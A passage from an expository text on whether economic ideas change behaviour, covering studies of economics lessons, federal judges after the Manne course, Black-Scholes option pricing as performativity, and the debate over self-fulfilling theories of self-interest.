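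Other economists have found an immediate effect. John Ifcher and Homa Zarghamee (2018) randomly assigned some participants a short lesson that included the assumption of self-interest. In several games played for money, including the ultimatum game, those participants then behaved more as payoff maximisation predicts. Perhaps the lesson made them think that self-interest was the right way to play these games. That would explain why a short lesson can change behaviour the same day even though a whole course has no lasting effect.

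These studies are relevant to the assumption that people maximise their own payoffs, but not to the assumption that their choices are consistent. If an economics course did make students greedier, experimenters would have a reason to recruit people who have never studied economics.

### Judges who took a course in economics

Almost half of American federal judges attended an intensive economics course between 1976 and 1999. The legal scholar Henry Manne organised it, and the teachers included both Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. *Ideas Have Consequences* (2022), by Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu, compares the same judges' decisions before and after they attended. Judges of all backgrounds applied. The course was often oversubscribed, and the organisers admitted judges in order of application. This makes it less likely that the course attracted only judges who were already moving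 to the right.

After the economics course, judges used more economic language in their opinions, ruled against regulatory agencies more often, and gave longer criminal sentences. This is some of the best evidence that economic ideas affect people's lives, because a judge's decision can close a factory or keep someone in prison.

The rational-actor model is a plausible source of the effect on sentences. Becker argued in 1968 that people commit crimes when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost. If a burglar has a 10 per cent chance of going to prison for two years, his expected punishment is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 years. Doubling either the sentence or the chance of catching him raises it to 0.4 years, so the model doesn't imply that longer sentences are the better choice. But a judge can change only the sentence, and might leave the course thinking mainly about that.

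The study of judges supports the claim that economics has a political function, but it doesn't test whether the model is true. We can't infer from the judges' decisions whether burglars respond to longer sentences. The model can also have political effects that it doesn't strictly imply. A course that spent more time on pollution and monopoly might have made the same judges more sympathetic to regulators.

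### Models that change what they describe

Some sociologists argue that economists can make their theories true by spreading them, an idea known as performativity. The best-known example concerns share options and comes from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who set it out with Yuval Millo in 2003 and in his book *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006). A typical option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, say $50, until a certain date. If the share rises to $60, she can use the option and gain $10, minus what she paid for it.

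In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what such an option should cost. It uses the share price, the fixed price, the time left, the interest rate and the share's volatility, which is how much the share price tends to move. All of these except volatility are easy to look up, so we can put an option's market price into the formula and solve for volatility. If the formula is right, two options on the same share that expire on the same day should give the same volatility, even if their fixed prices differ.

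When organised options trading began in Chicago in 1973, prices did not fit the Black-Scholes formula well, but within a few years they fitted closely. MacKenzie found that traders had meanwhile started to use the formula. Black sold sheets of calculated prices, which traders carried onto the exchange floor to look for options that were too cheap or too expensive. Their trades pushed prices towards the formula. MacKenzie acknowledged that trading had also become cheaper and easier in those years, which could have improved the fit even if nobody had used the sheets.

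The fit did not last beyond the stock market crash of October 1987. Options that protect their owners against a steep fall then became more expensive than the formula implies, and they stayed that way. MacKenzie suggests that economic theory may have helped cause the crash. Many large investors had followed a strategy based on option theory that required them to sell shares as prices fell, and their selling may have pushed prices down further. If so, using the theory helped make it less accurate.

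This example involves rational choice only in a limited way, because the formula assumes that traders will take any riskless profit but doesn't depend on anyone's utility function. But if traders set their prices with the formula, a match between the prices and the formula doesn't independently confirm the theory. Harbaugh and colleagues had a similar problem when economists who knew about GARP chose their snacks so as to pass the test.

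Fabrizio Ferraro, Jeffrey Pfeffer and Robert Sutton extended the argument to self-interest in *Economics Language and Assumptions* (2005). They described three ways in which a theory of selfish behaviour could become true:

- Managers who expect employees to shirk watch them closely and pay them by results, and employees then do only what the managers measure and pay for.
- People come to see self-interest as normal, and feel foolish or suspect if they act otherwise.
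- The language of economics changes how people understand a situation.

An experiment by Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross (2004) supports the point about language. They had people play a prisoner's dilemma with identical payoffs under one of two names. About a third cooperated at first when it was called the Wall Street Game, and about two-thirds when it was called the Community Game. But the experiment changed only the name, so it didn't test the effect of teaching people economics.

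Teppo Felin and Nicolai Foss replied in 2009 that a theory can't become true just because people believe it. They argued that a firm that pays its staff based on a false theory of motivation will tend to get poor results and lose out to firms with a better theory. On their view, the spread of performance pay may show that the theory behind it was already partly right. Ferraro and his colleagues answered that false beliefs can last if people never try the alternative. For example, a manager who always supervises her staff closely will not find out how they would have worked without close supervision.

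The two sides predict different results when a firm stops supervising its staff closely. If the staff shirked only because the managers expected it, their work should improve once they have had time to adjust, but if the managers had judged them correctly, it should get worse. Results will probably vary between workplaces, and neither a general theory of selfishness nor one of self-fulfilling beliefs allows for that unless it specifies the conditions in advance.
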